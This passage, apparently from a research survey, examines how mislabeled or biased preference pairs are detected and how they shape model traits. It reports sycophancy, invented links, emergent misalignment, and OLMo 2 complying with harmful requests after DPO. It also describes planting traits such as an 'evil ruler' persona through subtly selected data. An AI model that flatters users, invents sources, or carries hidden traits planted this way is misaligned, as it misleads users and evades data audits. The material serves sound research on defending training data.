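The direction of length bias depends on the model. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging about 171 words, and had a language model pad them to about 477. An older reward model was at chance when it compared the short correct solutions with incorrect ones, but it chose the padded solutions at a high rate. Several newer models penalized the padding, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Two outside models can therefore flag opposite sets of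 labels, which may be useful because a disagreement that correlates with length points to a bias in at least one of them.

Researchers can also remove a known bias from the outside model before using it. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates padded from concise answers and subtracted it. This reduced the length bias without a significant loss of accuracy, and the same technique worked for hedging and answer position. They classify sycophancy, the bias in the example, as too complex for this technique.

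Correcting one bias can also cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some real information about quality, so suppressing one can increase reliance on the others. It cites earlier work in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses weakened the link between reward and length. Balancing also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

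### Letting the error rate depend on the pair

Many noise-correction methods assume one flip rate for all pairs, which seems ill-suited to a bias that affects only certain prompts. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair and uses

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

where p is the probability that people really prefer the response recorded as chosen. If ε is above one half, training pushes the model toward the rejected response, so the method can in principle overturn a local majority.

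FA-DPO estimates ε from the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards, using only the average and absolute difference of each. Reversing the label would not change these features, so FA-DPO can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, but it has no direct way to learn that their mistakes favor agreement.

In the 1,000 pairs about false claims, the labels alone can't settle the question. All of these explanations fit them equally well:

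| People who really prefer agreement | Flip rate | Labels that favor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 70% |

The third row describes a dataset in which most of the labels are wrong. The method could select it over the first row only if it started from the assumption that people prefer the correct answer. The paper's convergence theorem for the flip estimates makes that assumption by requiring a model with accurate preference probabilities. But a model trained on these labels would end up matching the first row.

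FA-DPO does well when the rest of the data supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers flipped every label for which a formula based on the pair's features gave a flip probability above 80%. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped this way, a small model trained with FA-DPO reached 70.8% accuracy on clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. On the Golden HH dataset, the figures were 98.8% and 58.6%.

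Because the formula decided which labels to flip, nearly all pairs of certain kinds had wrong labels. FA-DPO could still recover because the model learned what a good response looks like from the other pairs, and this carried over to the mislabeled ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports that fitting the flip estimates early, before the model had learned the errors, gave 97% to 99% accuracy on Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped. Without this warm-up, accuracy was between 77% and 85%.

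Sycophancy is harder to flag because agreeing with the user is a simple pattern that a model can learn early, and accurate labels on other prompts don't contradict it. A researcher who already suspected the bias could add a feature that marks prompts containing a false claim. FA-DPO might then assign those prompts a high flip rate, but only if the model still preferred correct answers at that point in training.

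### When robust training follows the bias

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, ran a test that comes close to the 700-to-300 case. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons after flipping labels in a way that favored shorter responses. They compared ordinary DPO with Dr. DPO, an existing method for noisy labels, and with their own method, GAPO. The table gives accuracy on test pairs:

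| Labels flipped toward shorter responses | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random label flips, even 40%. But when the flips all favored shorter responses, it fell below ordinary DPO at a 20% flip rate and stayed below it at higher rates. Its accuracy on test pairs was also below 50%.

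The four-step argument may explain this result. Dr. DPO gives more weight to the pairs in a batch that the model already fits well. Suppose annotators preferred the longer response in 550 of 1,000 pairs. Flipping 200 of those labels leaves 350 that favor the longer response and 650 that favor the shorter one, although only a fifth of all labels have changed. The flipped labels now agree with the majority, so the model fits them well and Dr. DPO increases their weight. The paper doesn't report the weights in this test, so this explanation is a guess. DPO's unusually low score at 10% suggests that chance moves these figures by a few points, but Dr. DPO scores below DPO at all three higher rates.

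GAPO sets the weights differently. For each batch, it temporarily changes the model in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then measures how far each pair's margin falls. Pairs with larger falls get less weight. Other things being equal, the fall is larger for a pair that pushes the model the same way as the rest of the batch, which may be why GAPO doesn't simply reinforce the majority. It still lost almost 15 points as flips rose from none to 40%, and at 40% it only tied with ordinary DPO.

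GAPO's weights are not a good flag either. When Cho, Kim and Kim flipped 20% of labels at random, only 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels.

### Leaving the bias out of the model

The cruder model in the example flagged the right labels because it couldn't detect agreement. Gaebler and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this idea on gender bias. A model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person whose name and pronouns varied. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favor the stereotypical job.

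Language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the share of altered labels grew, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. Recommendations changed little when the reward was instead a weighted sum of scores for named behaviors. One of those behaviors is treating people differently because of their demographics, but its score doesn't record which group benefits, so the reward could penalize unequal treatment but had no direct way to favor a stereotype.

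Gaebler and colleagues used this reward to select training responses, not to look for bad labels. Used as a flag, it should at least not give stereotypical labels high margins just because they are stereotypical. It could still pick up the bias through other behaviors that correlate with it. Someone also has to decide in advance what the reward is not allowed to represent.

### Records of who labeled and when

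Margins are calculated without information about where a label came from, but dataset builders often have some. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed a rater-state audit in 2026 that would check for effects of stress using records of when people labeled and, if available, who they were. If stress shifts preferences, labels should drift within a session or change after an annotator has seen many distressing prompts. Several annotators' labels might also shift together when a company changes its instructions.

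Even a small shift could survive training. In one illustration, 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. That moves an even split to 53% and adds about 0.12 to the reward gap, which would be too little to make any individual margin look suspicious.

To detect a shift from 50% to 53% with reasonable confidence, a researcher needs about 2,200 independent labels from each of two periods or groups. But annotators who work together may give similar answers. If they work in teams of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones by the paper's formula. The researcher would then need about 46,000 labels from each period or group. These numbers are illustrative because neither the correlation nor the effect of stress has been measured.

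This kind of audit works only if the bias varies between people or over time. If every annotator favored agreement equally in every session, the records would show nothing unusual. Held-out labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the bias either.

For sycophancy, it might be useful to compare annotators who wrote the prompt with annotators who didn't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because they may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies in their own conversations, so having independent annotators relabel a sample would test this conjecture on a widely used dataset.

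### A small trusted set

The most direct remedy is a set of pairs whose labels are known to be free of the bias. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use such a set to estimate how each training pair affects the reward model's loss on it, and they flag the training pairs that raise that loss most.

Unlike a margin, this score doesn't depend on which side has more labels. In the example, each label for agreement pushes w up and each label for the correct response pushes it down. Raising w increases the loss on trusted pairs that favor the correct response. All 700 sycophantic labels therefore count as harmful and all 300 correct ones as helpful, even though the margins favor the sycophantic labels.

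The researchers tested the method on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, after changing 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response. With only 171 trusted pairs, it found the changed labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detection methods. It also beat them at finding labels changed to favor longer responses, although that test used 2,629 trusted pairs. On the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabeled.

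The planted labels were a small minority of the dataset, so the experiment doesn't directly test the case where the bias dominates. The 47% figure also means that reversing every flagged label would have damaged slightly more labels than it corrected. Still, the method gets information about direction that the suspect labels can't provide.

A trusted set can also be used to check ordinary margin flags. Before removing any training pairs, a researcher can score 100 trusted pairs that each set a correct answer against an agreeable one. If the reward model prefers the agreeable answer in about 70 of them, low margins on similar training pairs are more likely to mark good labels than bad ones. The check takes little work once the trusted pairs exist, but Min and colleagues had to build a separate set for each bias they looked for, and researchers can't build one for a bias they haven't thought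 of.

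## Whether flagged pairs are the ones behind unwanted traits

Developers clean preference data partly to keep a model from learning unwanted traits. A margin flag helps with this only if it marks the pairs that contribute to the trait. To test this, a researcher would rank the same pairs twice, once by margin and once by how much each pair contributes to the trait, and check how much the tops of the two lists overlap. The researcher would then remove the same number of pairs from the top of each list, and at random for comparison, retrain on each reduced dataset, and measure the trait.

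Each study below covers part of that test, so the evidence is indirect. Most rank examples by their contribution to a trait but don't compare that ranking with margins. One makes that comparison, but it measures a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rather than an assistant's behavior.

### How hard a pair pushes, and in which direction

The DPO gradient gives a reason to expect the two rankings to differ. A small training step on one pair changes a trait by roughly

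change in trait = step size × β × σ(−m) × a

where m is the pair's margin and a is its alignment with the trait. The alignment is positive if making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely also strengthens the trait. It is zero if the pair has nothing to do with the trait. (Mathematically, a is the dot product of two gradients, that of the trait and that of log π(chosen) − log π(rejected).)

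The margin affects only how hard the pair pushes. Suppose the trait is complying with harmful requests:

| Pair | Margin | σ(−m) | a | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label on an arithmetic question | −2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance chosen over refusal, like most similar pairs | 2 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Compliance chosen over refusal, unlike most similar pairs | −2 | 0.88 | 5 | 4.4 |

A flag for negative margins marks the arithmetic pair, which doesn't affect the trait, and the compliance pair with a margin of −2, which has the largest effect per step. It misses the compliance pair with a margin of 2, and eight such pairs have more effect than a single pair at −2. Because DPO margins start at zero, the pair that ends at 2 also started with a product of 2.5 and had much of its effect before its margin looked safe.

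### A harmful habit traced to 30,000 pairs

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire traced an unwanted trait in OLMo 2 to individual preference pairs. They compared the 7-billion-parameter model just before and just after DPO. Both versions refused plain harmful requests, such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also asked for no more than 50 words, the earlier version still refused, but the DPO version complied in 95% of attempts. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

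To find the responsible pairs, they built a probe from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that the model complied with only after DPO and only when given a formatting instruction. For each prompt, they ran the pre-DPO and post-DPO models' responses through the pre-DPO model and subtracted its activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The probe is the average of these 150 differences. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations made that model comply too, mostly when the prompt had a formatting instruction, which suggests that the probe captures this particular behavior.

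Each training pair has a difference between the activations for its chosen response and those for its rejected one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. The score estimates the alignment a and doesn't use the margin.

The researchers changed the training data in three ways, reran DPO, and tested the resulting models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real conversations.

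| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. With 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a language model's toxicity ratings and a gradient-based method, but it did worse than both when the fewest pairs were removed.

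The 84% figure probably comes from a cut much larger than 30,000 pairs. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs, or more than 120,000, would include a response from at least one of any four models. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models.

The highest-scoring pairs look mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the chosen response provides it, and the rejected response declines. Goodfire takes the success of label swapping as a sign that the data contains systematic labeling errors. But swapping the labels on any pairs that teach a behavior should reduce that behavior, even if the original labels were right.

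Whether the labels are wrong depends on what the labeling rule was meant to favor. GPT-4o rated the responses against a rubric, and the highest-rated response became the chosen one. If the rubric gave more weight to following instructions than to declining crude requests, these labels are as intended, and the fault is in the rule.

The dataset also contains pairs with the opposite label. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. One of these chosen responses refuses a harmless request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The labels on such requests therefore conflict, and a margin flag would mark the pairs with the less common label.

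### When a margin flag would have caught them

Goodfire's article gives no margins for these pairs, so one can only reason about what a flag would have done. As with the pairs about false claims, the answer depends on which pairs a reward model treats as comparable. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in which one response complies with a harmful request and the other refuses:

| Type of request | Pairs | Labels for compliance |
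|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8,000 | 2,000 (25%) |
| With a formatting instruction | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) |
| All | 10,000 | 3,400 (34%) |

A reward model that ignores formatting instructions learns to score refusals above compliance. It gives all 3,400 pairs labeled in favor of compliance a margin of −0.66, so flagging negative margins flags all of them, including the 1,400 behind the unwanted habit.

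A reward model that detects the formatting instructions learns one rule for requests that have them and another for plain requests. On plain requests, labels for compliance have a margin of −1.10, and the flag marks them. On requests with formatting instructions, labels for compliance have a margin of 0.85, so the flag does not mark them, but it does mark the 600 labels for refusal. Removing all the flagged pairs would therefore make the habit stronger.

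OLMo 2 behaved more like the second model, since after DPO it refused plain requests and complied with formatted ones. Suppose it had a 1% chance of complying with the formatted request about a competitor before DPO. Rising to 95% moves the log-odds of compliance from −4.6 to 2.9. Under the DPO formula, such a rise means the trained model's implied reward on that prompt is higher for compliance than for refusal. Training pairs that resemble it probably ended up with positive margins too, so a flag based on the model's own final margins would have missed them, though this is a guess from one prompt.

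An outside reward model trained on safety data would have had a better chance of flagging these pairs. It would probably score the refusal higher with or without a formatting instruction, and so give many of the pairs negative margins. It might also flag pairs where complying was fine, such as a crude joke that hurts nobody.

Even then, the flag would be imprecise for this trait. Flagging the lowest 20% of margins in OLMo 2's data would select 75,600 pairs. If margins were unrelated to the probe's scores, about 6,000 of the 30,000 high-scoring pairs would be flagged by chance. If all 30,000 were flagged, 60% of the flagged pairs would still be ones the probe didn't select.

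### Reward gaps compared with safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, some with a recognizable meaning. Of its 16,384 features, they kept 32 as clearly related to safety.

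A pair's safety score compares the activity of these features in its two responses, adjusted for length. It is low when the chosen response looks less safe than the rejected one. Shi and colleagues removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores and trained a new reward model on the rest. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of pairs according to reward margin (presumably the lowest ones) or at random. They measured the new models' accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench. The first three result columns are for the 1-billion-parameter model and the last three for the 3-billion-parameter model:

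| Pairs removed | 1B, random | 1B, margin | 1B, safety score | 3B, random | 3B, margin | 3B, safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 92.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| 4% | 93.0 | 92.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| 6% | 92.0 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 95.8 |

(The paper gives conflicting figures for 8%.)

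Across these four removal sizes, removal by margin beat random removal by an average of only 0.3 points for each model. Removal by safety score beat it by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. With random removal, the smaller model's accuracy ranged from 91.2 to 93.0, so any single one-point difference could be chance. But removal by safety score did better in all eight comparisons.

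The reward-gap ranking might have done better with margins from held-out folds, because the reward models scored the same pairs they had trained on for two epochs and may have memorized some of the wrong labels. The test also measures reward models, not the assistants that a developer would train with them.

In a separate test, reversing the labels on 5% of pairs, chosen by reward gap, lowered the larger model's chat accuracy from 89% to 54%. Choosing the pairs by safety score instead left chat accuracy at about 90% but lowered safety accuracy more than choosing by reward gap did.

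### Training loss compared with influence

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a loss ranking with an influence ranking and then retrains, though it uses ordinary fine-tuning examples instead of comparison pairs. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. After OLMo 3 7B was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

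They estimated each example's influence on those answers from gradients, removed 20% of the examples, and retrained 12 times for each condition. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential examples lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%. Ranking the examples by training loss or by length gave little or no indication of which ones mattered. The result was the same for bad advice about cars and education.

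This fits the formula for a pair's push, since loss is closely tied to the size of an example's push but not to its direction. But it isn't a test of flipped labels, because all the examples were bad advice, with no good ones for an error to stand out from.

A second experiment did include good advice. When half the examples were good, a safety classifier called WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet removing the most influential 20% left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful. A method that is better at finding bad examples can therefore be worse at finding the ones that do the most damage.

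The most damaging examples also vary from model to model. For the car advice, influence rankings correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs of models, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for reruns of the same model. For the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. A developer who used a different model to look for harmful examples would miss some of the most damaging ones.

A small subset of the data can still cause much of a trait like this. In *Concept Influence* (2026), models trained on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest misalignment scores could become substantially more "evil" than models trained on the full mixture of good and bad data.

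### Traits from labels that follow the rule

Some unwanted traits come from pairs with labels that look reasonable. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset before training on it. They worked mostly with Dolci, the data behind the later OLMo models, which has about 260,000 pairs according to Goodfire's companion article, *Predictive Data Debugging*.

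The method groups pairs with similar content. For each group, it calculates how much more often a concept appears in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, then subtracts the same figure for the rest of the data. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, as in *SAFER*. Earlier work, including *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025), also used interpretability tools to describe datasets, but Bhalla and colleagues say it didn't check the descriptions by training a model at this scale.

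The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept increased or decreased after DPO. A second version of the method, which starts from groups of similar prompts, explained 58%. Those groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, but they pointed to some odd behaviors that became more common after DPO:

- The model added more links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics, and the links were almost always invented.
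- It praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, although its sycophancy on general tests barely changed.
- It wrote fan fiction about strange subjects that it had previously declined to write about.
- It got better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from.

Links are an example of how this can happen without anyone mislabeling a pair. A response with links looks more helpful than one without, and Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred responses with links even when the links led nowhere. Suppose a group has 260 pairs. Only the chosen response has links in 156 of them, only the rejected response has links in 52, and the other 52 pairs show no difference. Links then appear in the chosen response 40 percentage points more often than in the rejected one. If the figure for the rest of the data is 10 points, the group's figure is 30 points higher, or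 about six standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Flagging individual pairs with negative margins would catch the wrong ones here, because more labels favor links than oppose them. It would flag the 52 pairs where only the rejected response has links and miss all 156 pairs that teach the model to add links.

Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts in Dolci, they generated pairs in which the chosen response mentioned goblins and the rejected one answered normally. They had already made a similar change to the earlier fine-tuning data. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire reports that the method found this habit and that changes to training removed it.

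A margin flag would almost certainly have missed the planted pairs, because the rest of the data likely contains almost nothing that discourages mentioning goblins.

Dolci also contains pairs more like those in OLMo 2's data, in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request, often because the request is framed as fiction. Models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on this data. Removing such pairs stops a model from learning from them but can't teach it to refuse more often than before. Bhalla and colleagues got more consistent results by subtracting a concept's score from the reward during training, which can also strengthen a desired behavior.

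Knowing which pairs showed an odd behavior wasn't always enough to prevent it. The best change to training produced a statistically reliable reduction only in invented links. When the researchers removed the fan fiction pairs by searching for telltale text, DPO still made that behavior more common. DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned from the earlier fine-tuning data, which contained a larger group of similar examples.

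### Traits with no small set of responsible examples

Rosser and Lee found that removing the most suspicious examples often has no effect. They studied supervised fine-tuning, so their results apply to preference pairs only by analogy. To save computing power, they started from an intermediate version of OLMo 3 7B and trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the original fine-tuning data.

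They chose seven behaviors that became more common after this training: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they scored the examples with a probe, a language-model judge, activation differences and estimated influence, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained.

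For most behaviors, none of the methods did better than removing the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the clear exception. A probe also appeared to reduce how often the model cited ethical frameworks, but that training run seems to have gone badly, because the resulting model scored like an untrained one on every other behavior too.

Removing 2,500 examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, which is especially surprising because fewer than 0.2% of the 25,000 examples, or about 50, contained wording of this kind. Bold formatting didn't decline either, even when the researchers stripped the bold markers from all the training data. Of the seven behaviors, all but refusal also appeared, some less strongly, in models trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems.

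To check that the scoring methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. They used each method to remove 6,000 examples and then measured emergent misalignment:

| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Estimated influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
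| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Several methods can therefore remove a trait when a known set of examples causes it. Here too, finding more of the bad examples didn't always remove more of the trait. Filtering by influence estimates removed 191 more risky examples than filtering by activation differences, but left twice as many misaligned answers.

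Rosser and Lee suggest that each behavior could come from faint signals spread across most of the data. Alternatively, the model could already have learned the behaviors as parts of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant responses brings out. They lean toward the second explanation because OLMo 3's earlier training included assistant conversations, some from a dataset that its developers later reused for fine-tuning.

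There are several objections to drawing a broad conclusion from this:

- *The starting model had already seen similar data.* When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version that hadn't, removing 10% of the examples worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.
- *The small training run produced a weak assistant.* Only 49% of its answers scored above zero as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model and 14.5% for the starting model. Some of the apparent gain in each behavior may just reflect answering the question at all.
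- *The judge may have looked for the wrong thing.* Its instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. Removing 2,500 examples is a good test of the phrase "your feelings are valid" only if most of the 50 or so that contained it were among them.

The first two objections also apply to the bold formatting test, but the third doesn't, because the researchers edited the markers directly and didn't have to rank anything.

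Other work also finds that the examples behind a trait can look ordinary. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used gradients to find and remove training examples that weaken a model's safety. In many parts of the data, the removed examples had no discernible pattern. In others, the method removed simple coding tasks and program error messages at about 1.7 times the usual rate, and someone reading for harmful content would probably miss those.

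Removing examples has worked best for changing whether a model refuses or complies with harmful requests, both in OLMo 2's preference pairs and in Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning data. Success with refusals is therefore weak evidence that removal will work for diffuse traits such as flattery or political lean. A margin flag is at a further disadvantage with these traits, because even methods designed to find the responsible examples didn't beat random removal.

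### Ordinary pairs that add up to a trait

Researchers can also deliberately produce a trait by selecting ordinary pairs. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with an existing preference dataset and a system prompt, such as "always answer in Spanish." They measure how much the system prompt changes the log-probability that a model gives each response. A pair's score is the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected one.

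*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* keeps the pairs with the highest scores, leaves their labels unchanged, and trains a model on them without the instruction. The trained model answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The same procedure produced a fondness for a particular animal and an "evil ruler" persona. The paper reports that the selected pairs also had these effects on models with different architectures.

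The trait appears because many weak pushes add up. Suppose each selected pair pushes toward the trait by 0.02 on average, with random variation of 1 in either direction. Over 100 pairs, the expected total is 2, which random variation of about 10 would hide. Over 25,000 pairs, the expected total is 500, and the random variation is only about 158. No single pair looks suspicious in either case, and all the labels may be correct.

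The selection score is the DPO margin with β set to 1, the instructed model in place of the model in training, and the uninstructed model in place of the reference. Suppose the instruction is to agree with the user, and it raises the log-probability of the agreeable answer about the Great Wall by 5 and lowers that of the correction by 4. If the label favors the agreeable answer, the score is 9. The pair about poaching an egg might score 0.3. Here a *high* margin identifies the pairs that teach the trait, whereas a flag for wrong labels looks for low margins.

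A researcher could use this score to check whether removing flagged pairs shifts the remaining data toward an unwanted trait. Suppose 10,000 pairs have an average sycophancy score of zero, and the 2,000 with the lowest reward margins average −0.4. Removing those 2,000 raises the dataset's average to 0.1, a small shift toward sycophancy. The calculation requires no retraining, but finding out whether so small a shift matters would require a training run.

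Removing the responsible examples is difficult when each contributes so little. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studied training data that passes on a trait without any visible reference to it, and found that filtering out individual tokens worked much better than filtering out whole examples. This suggests that flagging entire pairs may not work well.

The selection score also requires someone to name the trait first. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) start from the data instead. Their method, SALVE, searches for the instruction that would make the data most probable, which for preference pairs means the one with the lowest DPO loss. When they used it on number sequences written by a model with a secret favorite animal, it identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also reliably detected the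 instruction they had used to select sets of real preference pairs with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. When they mixed trait-carrying number sequences with unrelated data, SALVE still identified the trait whenever the mixture was strong enough to change a model's behavior.
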